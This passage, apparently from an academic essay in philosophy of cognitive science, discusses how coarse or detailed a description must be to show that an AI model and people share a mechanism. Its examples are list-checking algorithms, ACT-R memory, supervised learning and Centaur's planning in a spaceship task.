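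We can't apply this method to a person in the same way, because we can't rewire the irrelevant parts of a brain to make variants. Other people's brains could serve as the variants instead. Cao and Yamins's second condition already works somewhat like this, since it uses the relation between two individuals as the standard for a model. The substitution is risky because two people may do the same task in different ways, and treating them as variants of one mechanism would then set the standard too low.

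### How coarse a description can be

Whether Sun and Toneva's six algorithms are the same depends on how much detail we use to describe them. All six can be described as "check the list", and four as "sort the list and then check it", but no two are the same when described in full detail. Sun and Toneva found that attempts to define sameness without choosing a level of abstraction lead to pathological results, so they define it relative to a chosen level.

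We still have to choose a level of description. "Checks the list" is too coarse because it only restates the phenomenon, so every system that does the task satisfies it. "Sorts first" is informative because a system could do the task without sorting. A description is therefore informative about a shared mechanism only if it excludes some possible systems with the same behaviour. By this standard, "stores facts and finds the relevant ones" is too coarse to show that ACT-R and a searchable store have the same kind of memory. "Retrieves a fact faster the more recently it has used it" is better, but a programmer could make any database fit that description by adding suitable delays. We would also want to know whether changing a fact's activation changes both how quickly and how reliably the system retrieves it.

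Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, addresses the same problem for learning. Rothschild asks what we could find out about people if today's AI turned out to be a good model of how they learn, and avoids comparing brains with particular kinds of network. Rothschild proposes that the common feature is *supervised learning*, in which a system compares its output with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the error. A language model gets its targets from the text itself, by predicting the next word and comparing its prediction with the actual one.

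Rothschild admits that almost any learning can be described in this way, since some signal can always count as a correction. The claim is interesting only if the signal is precise enough to drive learning in practice. For people, it would also help to say what the signal is and what it changes. For example, "people change their expectations gradually, in proportion to the error" would be false of someone who grasped a rule from a single example, a case that the vaguer "people learn from their mistakes" does not clearly rule out.

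More detail is not always better, though. Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that people in the spaceship task plan less when they have to hold other things in memory. Suppose researchers looked inside Centaur and found that it combines the chances of reaching each planet with the planets' values. Centaur would then share a planning mechanism with people under a description that mentions only those steps, and this description could be enough to explain why an undistracted person chooses one spaceship over the other. To explain why a distracted person plans less, the description would also have to include a memory with limited capacity, which people have but no one has shown that Centaur has.
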